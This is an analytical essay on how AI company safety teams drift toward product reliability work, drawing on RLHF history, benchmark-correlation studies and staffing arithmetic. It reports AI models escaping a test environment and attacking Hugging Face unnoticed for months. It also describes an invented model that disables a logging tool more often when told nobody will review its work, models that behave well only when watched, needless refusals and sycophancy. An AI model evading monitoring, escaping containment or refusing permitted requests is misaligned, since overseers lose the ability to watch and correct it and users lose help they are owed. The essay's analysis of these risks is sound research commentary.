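# When AI safety teams become product reliability teams in practice

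## What do safety teams at AI companies do, and when has one become a product reliability team?

Companies that train large AI models usually have a safety team, whose stated job is to prevent those models from causing serious harm. They also do product reliability work, which means getting their released models to follow instructions, avoid errors and refuse at the right moments. The two kinds of work draw on much the same skills, tools and training data, so a safety team can spend more and more of its time on product reliability while keeping its name, budget and staff. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety research at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, described a similar change in the company as a whole at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization," she testified, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices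 under legal scrutiny*. Whether a particular safety team has changed in the same way is harder to establish, and depends on what the team was doing to begin with.

### The kinds of work

Zico Kolter told the court at the same trial that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and leads its safety panel, which Fortune (2025) profiled. techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a copy of The Verge's live coverage, lists the groups he named. A safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team handles the company's rules on catastrophic risk, an alignment team helps train models to "align with human values", a model policy team writes the rules of behaviour, and other teams carry out investigations. The total doesn't show how many people are in each group, which matters because some groups work much more closely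 on the product than others.

Safeguards and moderation are the safety work closest to product reliability. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a small model that reads a user's message or a draft answer and estimates how likely it is to involve, say, weapon-making. The system blocks the exchange if the estimate is above some threshold. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches 95% of those attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It will then block more than 100 innocent messages for each harmful one it catches. These numbers are invented, but when real attacks are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent messages, and the people who run it will hear customers' complaints every day.

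OpenAI sets out its rules for model behaviour in a document called the model spec. It covers, for example, whose instructions prevail when a developer and a user disagree, and which requests the model should decline. Writing it involves moral judgment and many decisions about tone.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes building tests for dangerous capabilities from a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by what route, and concentrating on the capabilities that would make the harm possible. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what threshold it sets for each in advance, and what precautions it must take if a model crosses one. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, originally covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear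 weapons. In August 2026 the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached what it called a critical threshold, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Outsiders learn about these tests mainly from the system card, a report that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies normally publish the card when they release the model, so writing it is safety work tied to a launch date, and a model that the company uses only internally may never get one.

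Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. Their best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. They usually estimate the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's, so equal scores give 50% and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The engineers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier output, because otherwise the model tends to drift toward strange text that scores well. The procedure is not specific to safety, since a company can instruct its raters to prefer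 answers that decline to explain nerve agents or answers with a warmer tone.

The remaining job is overseeing internal deployment, which is the company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for research, testing and engineering. This means limiting what those models can access, recording what they do and having someone read the records. No group on Kolter's list has this as its stated responsibility, though one of them may well do it.

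In practice, the kinds of work mix. According to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems at OpenAI from 2024 until July 2026, was responsible for alignment, dangerous-capability evaluations and rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules. A manager with that range of duties can move people from work on catastrophic risk to work on refusal behaviour without changing the organisation chart.

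### The objection that reliability is safety

Perhaps such a move would do no harm. A model that reliably does what people ask is safer than one that doesn't, so much of what looks like customer service is safety work. If a customer tells a coding agent to tidy a test folder and it deletes the live database instead, the engineer who fixes the fault has improved both reliability and safety. The more work people hand over to AI agents, the more damage a misread instruction can do.

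OpenAI's public material relies on this overlap. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* says that feedback from real use makes the company's AI "safer and more helpful", as if the two came together. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, to arrive in a single jump that developers could only rehearse for, and it withheld its early model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that a developer makes each one safe by studying how the previous one behaves in use, in a passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. If OpenAI is right, contact with customers is a safety team's best source of evidence, and a team that keeps its distance from the product loses that evidence.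 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, drew the organisational conclusion in July 2026, when he told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, disagrees. On resigning in 2026, he wrote in The Atlantic that learning by trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays the essay. His point does not fully refute the objection, because periodic failures are tolerable if each is small and teaches something. The dispute therefore depends on how large the next failure could be. OpenAI is more careful on that question than in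 its slogans, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

The objection therefore holds only under certain conditions. Making a model more reliable also makes it safer when there is a customer who does not want the harm and would be the one to suffer it, and when somebody would notice the harm. If any of these conditions is missing, reliability work and safety work are no longer the same.

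A model's obedience (its readiness to do what its user or developer asks) is dangerous when the request is harmful. A model that writes working malware on demand has followed its instructions perfectly, and getting better at following instructions would make it more dangerous.

Harm to third parties is less obvious. Suppose a user asks the model for a warm, persuasive letter urging an elderly aunt to sign over her house, and rates the result highly. The aunt doesn't rate the letter, so the product team's metrics won't include her loss unless someone at the company has thought about people in her position.

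A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims or uses means its developers did not intend, may behave well only when watched and show no visible fault for months. RLHF cannot correct behavior that raters never see, and it can even reward a model for merely appearing to behave well, because raters score what they see. Standard reliability tests also miss unobserved behavior, so such a model could pass every one. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former AI company researchers warned the New York City Council in October 2026 that safety fixes may be "duct tape that will fall off later". A patch that suppresses a symptom in testing but leaves its cause in place would fit that description.

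Finally, some systems have no customers, so no user can complain when they misbehave. In 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. TNW reports that this went on for months before anyone caught it.

### Four questions that define redirection

Redirection occurs when a safety team's agenda, measures of success or authority shifts toward product reliability work. One can check for it by asking who sets the team's agenda, what counts as success, what the team can stop, and which systems it covers.

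A safety team's agenda can come from a threat model or from a product launch schedule. When OpenAI set up its preparedness team, a colleague's recruiting post, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, described its job as evaluations, forecasting and risk assessment for catastrophic risk. The inclusion of forecasting suggests a threat model, because customers don't report problems that haven't happened yet. A team's reporting line, the chain of managers who set its priorities, budget and promotions, can suggest who decides its agenda but doesn't prove it. Since July 2026 OpenAI's safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, but a research executive could in principle keep a team focused on forecasting as firmly as an independent safety chief could.

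A safety team's measures of success often change before anyone announces a new agenda. The team can be judged on the dangerous behaviours it has found and explained, or on fewer needless refusals, higher user ratings and on-time launches. If promotions depend on the second set of measures, staff will learn to treat product reliability as their job, whatever is written in the team's charter.

A team's stop authority is its recognised power to delay or block a training run or release. A company can have a review process without giving its reviewers that power. NeuronFeed reports that Campbell testified that Microsoft deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. OpenAI did hold back a model in the slowdown of August 2026, but it has not said who made the decision, so it is hard to credit any particular team with stop authority.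 TNW notes that critics of the July reorganisation expect a safety team inside research to have less leverage to delay a product than one that reports separately. There is similar doubt about the power of Kolter's panel, though Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode told Fortune that he was "cautiously optimistic" about it, particularly if it can hire staff.

Coverage is the range of decisions the team's authority applies to. A team may have a firm veto over public releases but no say over a model that the company's engineers have been running for weeks.

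A safety team has been redirected to some degree if its answer to any one of these questions has shifted toward the product. It has become a product reliability team when all four answers come from the product.

A company can close, shrink or rename a safety team without redirecting its work. Kolter testified that other teams at OpenAI now do some of the research of two groups the company had dissolved. If so, part of those groups' agenda survived. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied it, but TNW found no disagreement that senior staff inside existing teams are responsible for biological and cyber risk. Whether this amounts to redirection depends on who sets those staff members' priorities and whether they can delay a launch. A team can also be completely redirected while it grows and keeps its title.

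Alder and Birch are two invented companies. Each has a Safety Systems team of 40 people and is three weeks from releasing a model.

At Alder, the safety team starts the week with a list from customer support of requests the model refused, including a nurse's question about what dose of paracetamol damages the liver and a novelist's request for a poisoning scene. Half the team writes new training examples, and refusals on a set of 5,000 harmless prompts fall from 300 to 100. The other half works through the launch checklist, drafting the system card and trying known tricks for getting around the safeguards. If they find something bad, they report it to the head of product, who decides what to do. The launch stays on schedule, which is what the team's quarterly review measures.

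At Birch, no customer has complained about anything the safety team is working on. The team gives the model a long programming job in a sealed copy of the company's own systems, where switching off a logging tool would save time. In 2,000 runs, the model switches the tool off 6 times. When the team repeats the test with an added line suggesting that nobody will review the work, the count rises to 40. Nobody knows yet whether the behavior is specific to this test or a sign of a more general tendency. Engineers have been using the model on internal systems for a month. The team suspends that access and delays the release by two weeks while it investigates.

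Alder's team did useful work. It got the nurse an answer she needed, which Birch's team would not have done. But Alder's team bases its agenda on the support queue and the launch date, measures its success by refusals and meeting deadlines, can't stop anything on its own, and looks only at the model about to ship. If the same model had been switching off logs at Alder, no one on the team would have had a reason to look. The team has undergone redirection if it once worked as Birch's team does. If Alder founded it to deal with refusals, it was a misnamed product reliability team from the first day.

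## Why does safety research so easily become product improvement?

Much technical safety research produces general methods for getting a model to do what somebody wants, and product teams can use those methods too. RLHF is the best-documented case because the researchers who developed it published their safety reasons for the work at the start and their commercial results five years later.

### How RLHF got from simulated robots to paying customers

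*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from a safety problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, which somebody has to specify. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but it is hard to write one for scrambling an egg, and a formula that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this difficulty to worries about misaligned AI and proposed learning the reward from people's judgments instead.

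In research with no obvious customer, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict their choices, the program controlling the robot or playing the game trained to score well with that network, and contractors then compared new clips. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Contractors judged less than 1% of what the program did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

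By 2022, OpenAI's main commercial service used the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text from the internet. GPT-3 often continued a request as if it were the start of a web page. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, who worked on both papers. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The retrained version, InstructGPT, answered that people went to the Moon and took pictures.

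OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps, with about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the engineers used these to train the reward model.
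3. The engineers then ran reinforcement learning against the reward model on 31,000 prompts, with the usual penalty for drift.

Most of the prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which developers send text to its models. For the main test, contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Retraining the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was, for the time being, a better investment than building larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. An alignment team had made a good business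 case for its work. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, predicted that even "purely capabilities focused folks" would be interested.

The safety results were more mixed. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but no fewer without that request. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, which people preferred to one over a hundred times its size, was slightly less truthful than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size on a test of common misconceptions. The researchers thought that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually followed instructions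 even when this could cause harm.

Some of this follows from decisions that were reasonable at the time. When a user asked for something harmful, being helpful conflicted with being harmless, and the researchers prioritized helpfulness during training. In the final evaluation they put harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They also stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because contractors had to speculate about how it would be used. Instead they asked more specific questions, such as whether the answer was violent or inappropriate for a customer assistant. Contractors can judge these things from the prompt and answer alone, but they can't judge how the answer affects someone outside the conversation.

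There was also a safety argument for pleasing customers. RLHF at first made the models worse at some standard academic tests, a decline that the researchers called an alignment tax. Companies may not adopt a safety technique that makes their models much worse, so safety researchers have good reason to develop techniques that preserve or improve the product. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that companies routinely fine-tune models on human data, but said the purpose of their own work was to advance alignment and not just to serve one company's needs. That difference in purpose is real, but the daily work could stay exactly the same if the researchers' managers came to care only about the product.

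In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first time the company applied its alignment research to its product.

InstructGPT's recipe is now outdated. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several methods that don't require a separate reward model. One of them, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model itself so that the preferred answer in a pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Another, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer, rather than pairs. Developers also have AI models do much of the rating, and they train heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. These changes make feedback cheaper and more plentiful, but they don't tie the training any more closely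 to safety, and a program that checks code has less to do with preventing harm than a human rater did.

### The dispute over whether RLHF did more harm than good

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, worked on RLHF until 2020. Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, his *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defended the decision to work on RLHF against people who believed the work had done more harm than good.

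His safety argument was that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people, perhaps with AI help, to evaluate its actions and train it toward the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't easily evaluate the consequences of a complicated plan, and because a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But researchers could hardly work on those failures before the simple version existed. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes him as calling RLHF a "basic solution" that would help people get to harder problems. One of these is getting debate to work, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

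He argued that RLHF had made little difference to anyone's revenue. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, he thought, and the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would build it anyway. Safety researchers were few and weren't trying to speed anything up, so he expected their accidental contribution to be small.

A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success, most of which the critic credited to RLHF. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and the critic estimated that this had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment. A defender of the work replied that if total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, this was an increase of 2% to 5%, which might bring AGI forward by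 a week or two. The critic thought the $10 billion was three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly toward AGI. Together, the two guesses imply that AGI would arrive three to ten weeks sooner. This range doesn't account for a possibility the critic considered less likely, that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

The participants found little evidence that isolated the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on examples of good answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. The defender thought the difference between them was modest, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, as an example of the commercially hopeless product a company gets without RLHF, but this relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Others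 attributed ChatGPT's popularity to its free, convenient chat window.

I don't put much weight on any of the figures. The argument that somebody else would have built RLHF is more interesting, but it helps Christiano less than it seems to. If it is right, his work did little to speed up either commercialisation or the arrival of a safety technique. The defender answered that doing things sooner still matters, which is true of sales as well as safety research. So the case for having developed RLHF early depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

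Christiano sets a similar standard, asking readers to reject "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. By that standard, a safety team that studies how RLHF fails is doing what he hoped for, while a team still improving RLHF years later because users like the results is doing product reliability work.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company could try to tell safety research from product improvement by giving its safety team a set of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that produce a score, and checking whether the scores improve. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such scores measure safety or just how capable a model is. The title refers to passing off gains in capability as gains in safety.

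To get a single number for capability, they first scored 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A Spearman correlation of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means reversed rankings.

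| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holding a good conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
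| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another anonymous model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated strings that defeat safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

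For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So MT-Bench, which developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, correlated more strongly with general capability than capability tests typically did with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability.

The lower half of the table doesn't fit that pattern. More capable models were more sycophantic, which is one known result of training on approval. They also knew more that would be useful to someone making a weapon, which is unsurprising because the benchmark scores models lower for having that knowledge. The figures in the middle are less reliable. With only 26 models, a correlation has to reach roughly 39% to differ from zero by the usual statistical test, so the results for Discrim-Eval and GCG are compatible with no relationship.

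Safety training may explain some of the high correlations, since the companies with the most capable models may also do the most of it, but it can't explain most of the pattern for MT-Bench and TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet had that kind of training, and the correlation was still 64.2% for MT-Bench and 69.7% for TruthfulQA.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is the clearest example of how capability gets into a safety score. A common measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. It adds the calibration error to a second term, the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's actual chance of being right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero and a second term of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is always 90% confident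 and right 90% of the time also has a calibration error of zero, but its second term is only 0.09. The second model's Brier score is much better, though both models are perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that keeps only the calibration error.

A safety team judged by the measures in the top half of the table would seem to make progress whenever the company trained a larger model, and it could also meet its targets by improving the product. A team judged by sycophancy or power-seeking would tend to see its results get worse with each larger model, and would have to explain why to people who were celebrating the model.

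Truthfulness still matters for safety, since a model that repeats fewer medical myths will hurt fewer people, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave such properties to the people who build bigger models, and work on problems that scale won't solve. They acknowledge a weakness in this advice in a companion post, *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*. A benchmark may follow capability only because it fails to capture the property it is supposed to measure, so the real problem could persist while the score improves. The correlations can also change. TruthfulQA scores were less correlated with capability among earlier models, and the researchers expected sycophancy to change in the same way. The models they tested all date from 2024 or before, so someone would have to repeat the analysis to know which benchmarks are a problem today.

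Safetywashing can happen without bad faith. Ren and colleagues think that companies do some of it for public relations and researchers do some of it to win grants, but they also describe "safety by association," in which people count a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it. A team whose work is drifting toward the product can therefore keep getting credit for safety because of its name, whatever it now works on. Warnings from benchmark designers also do little to prevent safetywashing. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions meant as a point of comparison, and scores on those questions mostly rise with a model's capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported those scores as a safety result.

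### What company publications show

Benchmarks show how a team might mistake product improvement for safety, but not what safety researchers at AI companies actually work on. The best public evidence of that is their publications.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and put each into the one category that fitted it best:

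- 31 papers (39%) were about enhancing human feedback, which covers RLHF and its possible successors.
- 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people can understand.
- 10 dealt with robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 with safety evaluations.
- 10 were spread over power-seeking, honesty, unlearning dangerous knowledge, and alternative designs that might be safer from the outset.
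- 1 (about 1%) was about model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem.
- None was about multi-agent safety, meaning the risks that arise when AI systems interact, and none was about controlling a model that is already misaligned.

Delaney and colleagues attribute the distribution to three corporate incentives: research may improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its models more useful. Work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does all three, because RLHF prevents embarrassing answers, reduces output that the law may prohibit, and above all makes a model much more pleasant to use.

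Companies have little commercial reason to study model organisms. News that a company built a deceptive model may alarm the public, and evidence of deception may encourage regulators to act. Documenting a danger may also make it harder for the company to defend itself against a negligence claim. The models are also too simple for developers to learn much from them about building a better product. Research on power-seeking has a different commercial problem, because a model that pursues its goals less persistently may be a less valuable agent.

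This explanation fits the two ends of the list well, but the same people counted the papers and proposed the explanation, so the fit is not an independent test. Interpretability fits less well, because it accounts for almost a quarter of the papers even though customers rarely notice it and its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason. If so, a company can sustain research that doesn't obviously help it sell anything, at least when its leaders want that research.

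The 39% also doesn't measure product work, because the category includes both RLHF, which companies can use immediately, and debate, which is the kind of harder problem Christiano hoped to reach. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the more usable work because it benefits them sooner, but they didn't count the two kinds separately.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, used language models to help sort 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. It found that company research was concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems such as bias in released models had declined. This complicates the idea that commercial pressure simply draws safety research toward customers, since that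 should produce more and more company papers about what happens when people use the products. Only about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes issues in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk that directs attention to the model itself and away from its uses. The difference between these explanations matters because researchers who study models before release out of fear of catastrophe are doing what a safety team is for. But the study's alignment category includes making models "functional, helpful, and harmless", so it can include both a paper on deception and a paper on better instruction following. Growth in that category could mean more work on catastrophic risk, more product reliability work, or both.

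I think the finding makes more sense if one separates improving a product from studying the harm it does. Only the first helps to sell the product. Some figures that Strauss and colleagues don't dwell on fit this explanation. After adjusting for shared authorship, the universities published about 2.3 generative AI papers for every company paper. The ratio of university to company papers was 53 to 8 on misinformation and 53 to 9 on medical uses, but 28 to 24 on accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors. The companies therefore came closest to matching the universities on a problem that paying customers complain about. The numbers are small and come from keyword searches, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

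The two counts end in July 2024 and March 2025, before much of the recent growth in AI agents. That growth has given companies stronger reasons to study misaligned behaviour and interactions between systems. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to do more research on control and power-seeking as models improved. Their zeros are therefore not reliable evidence about company research in 2026.

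Even an up-to-date count would leave out research that companies don't publish. They may withhold work that improves capabilities so that competitors can't copy it, which would make their published research look less commercial than their research as a whole. They may also withhold robustness work so that attackers can't learn from it, and the count would then miss some of the most serious safety work. Search rules can exclude published papers too. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, partly because relevant DeepMind work had a title that didn't match their search terms or a first author from another institution.

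The most important missing figure is staff time. A safety team of 40 might have four people who publish six interpretability papers a year and 36 who tune refusals for the next launch. A publication count would show only the interpretability work. If the company then moved three of the four to launch work, the count might not change for a year, because papers come out long after the research is done.

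## How does a safety team's work get redirected, step by step?

A safety team can end up doing product work without anyone deciding that it should. Birch, the invented company whose safety team studied a model that switched off its logs, could have a team like Alder's after a few busy years, even if every decision along the way looked sensible. Former OpenAI staff have described some of the steps in this sequence, but the evidence for others is mostly economic theory.

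### Launches fill the calendar

A researcher at Birch would probably first notice the change in her calendar. Before each release, her team tests the model for dangerous capabilities, tries to get around its safeguards and drafts the system card. She puts off her study of the missing logs because, unlike these jobs, it has no deadline.

Suppose a small team has 100 staff-weeks a year, about two people's work, and the checks for each launch take 8 staff-weeks.

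| Launches a year | Staff-weeks on launch checks | Staff-weeks left for other work |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 68 |
| 7 | 56 | 44 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 |

When launches rise from 4 to 10, the time left for other work falls by 71%, from 68 staff-weeks to 20, even though the team has lost no staff and no manager has cut any research. Whoever scheduled the extra launches may never have seen that figure of 20. To get back to 68, the company would have to expand the team by almost half, or find tools that cut each set of checks from 8 staff-weeks to 3.2. The checks can also grow, and at 10 staff-weeks each, ten launches would take up the team's whole year.

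OpenAI seems to face both pressures. In a July 2026 memo quoted in Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*, Mark Chen said that release cycles "have come down greatly". Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would require paperwork for training runs as well as releases.

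David Robinson's resignation essay is the nearest thing to first-hand testimony. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, an average of one every three and a half months, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). In the Chinese translation in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he adds that the sprinting left people little chance to consider major changes. Because Robinson's job was the launch reports, he saw more of the launch calendar than an interpretability researcher would have.

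Companies sometimes delay launches for safety checks, although the arithmetic assumes that launch dates are fixed. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders said it was "ok" if reaching their safety bar "pushes out release timelines". In the week Robinson's essay appeared, the company shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed its safety tests, according to Constantin. A team that spends 80 staff-weeks on tests that can stop a release is still doing safety work, but it loses the ability to choose its subjects. It has only the remaining 20 staff-weeks for problems that take longer than one release cycle to understand or that concern a model nobody plans to sell.

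### Incidents outrank research

Urgent product problems can take up those 20 weeks too. Suppose a screenshot of the model giving a cruel answer to a grieving user spreads online, and a manager asks the Birch researcher to help fix it by Friday. Her own research is on a behaviour that turned up in 6 of 2,000 runs, and she can't yet say whether it matters. Most people would work on the screenshot, because the user is a real person and journalists are calling.

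Robinson described what OpenAI calls iterative deployment as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). If that is right, part of the safety agenda depends by design on which problems emerge.

An incident can also pull effort toward misalignment rather than the product. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, attributes a change of course to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI responded by securing its research environments, extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and putting more into alignment research. But incidents seem to draw effort toward the problems people can see,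 and customers see product faults every day, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face went unnoticed for months.

The evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities showed what the model could do before anyone had been harmed. It could still compete with an incident for managers' attention because OpenAI had set a threshold in advance. The Birch researcher has no threshold for switching off logs, so her 6 runs don't oblige anyone to act.

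### Goals move to numbers the company already tracks

After a few quarters of this, the team's manager wants to show what it has achieved. The product teams already track needless refusals, user ratings and launch dates, so she borrows their metrics. The researcher's new goal is to cut refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 2%. Progress on finding out why the model switches off its logs is harder to measure, and a quarter of good work on that question might not produce an answer.

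Little is public about how AI companies set goals for safety staff, so the case for this step is mainly theoretical. It comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper on how employers should pay people with several tasks. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

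In a simple version of the model, a worker divides her effort between a measured task, m, and an unmeasured one, u. Her employer sees only a score, x = m + ε, where ε is random error, and pays her

w = αx + β

Here β is a fixed salary and α is the strength of the reward for a better score. C(m + u) is how tiring she finds the work. It depends only on her total hours, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other, which makes the two interchangeable. She will happily work a total of T hours without any reward, but each extra hour beyond T is more tiring than the last.

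Apart from a deduction for risk, which doesn't depend on how hard she works, her expected payoff is

αm + β − C(m + u)

If she moves one hour from u to m, her total hours and her cost stay the same, but her pay rises by α. Whenever α is above zero, she should therefore move every hour to m, leaving u = 0, and raise m until the cost of one more hour equals α. If α is zero, she doesn't care how she divides her T hours and will do as her employer asks.

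Suppose the researcher is content to work 40 hours a week, 20 on refusals and 20 on the logs. A bonus for reducing refusals might get her to work 45 hours, all on refusals. The company would gain 25 more hours of refusal work but lose all her work on the logs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the job is worth nothing to the employer if nobody does the unmeasured task. The employer then does best to set α at zero and pay a flat salary, even when the score is perfectly accurate, so a better metric for refusals wouldn't help.

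The all-or-nothing result depends on the two tasks being perfectly interchangeable. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general version they need not be, and as long as she does some of both, a small increase in α changes the effort on the unmeasured task at the rate

−c / (ab − c²)

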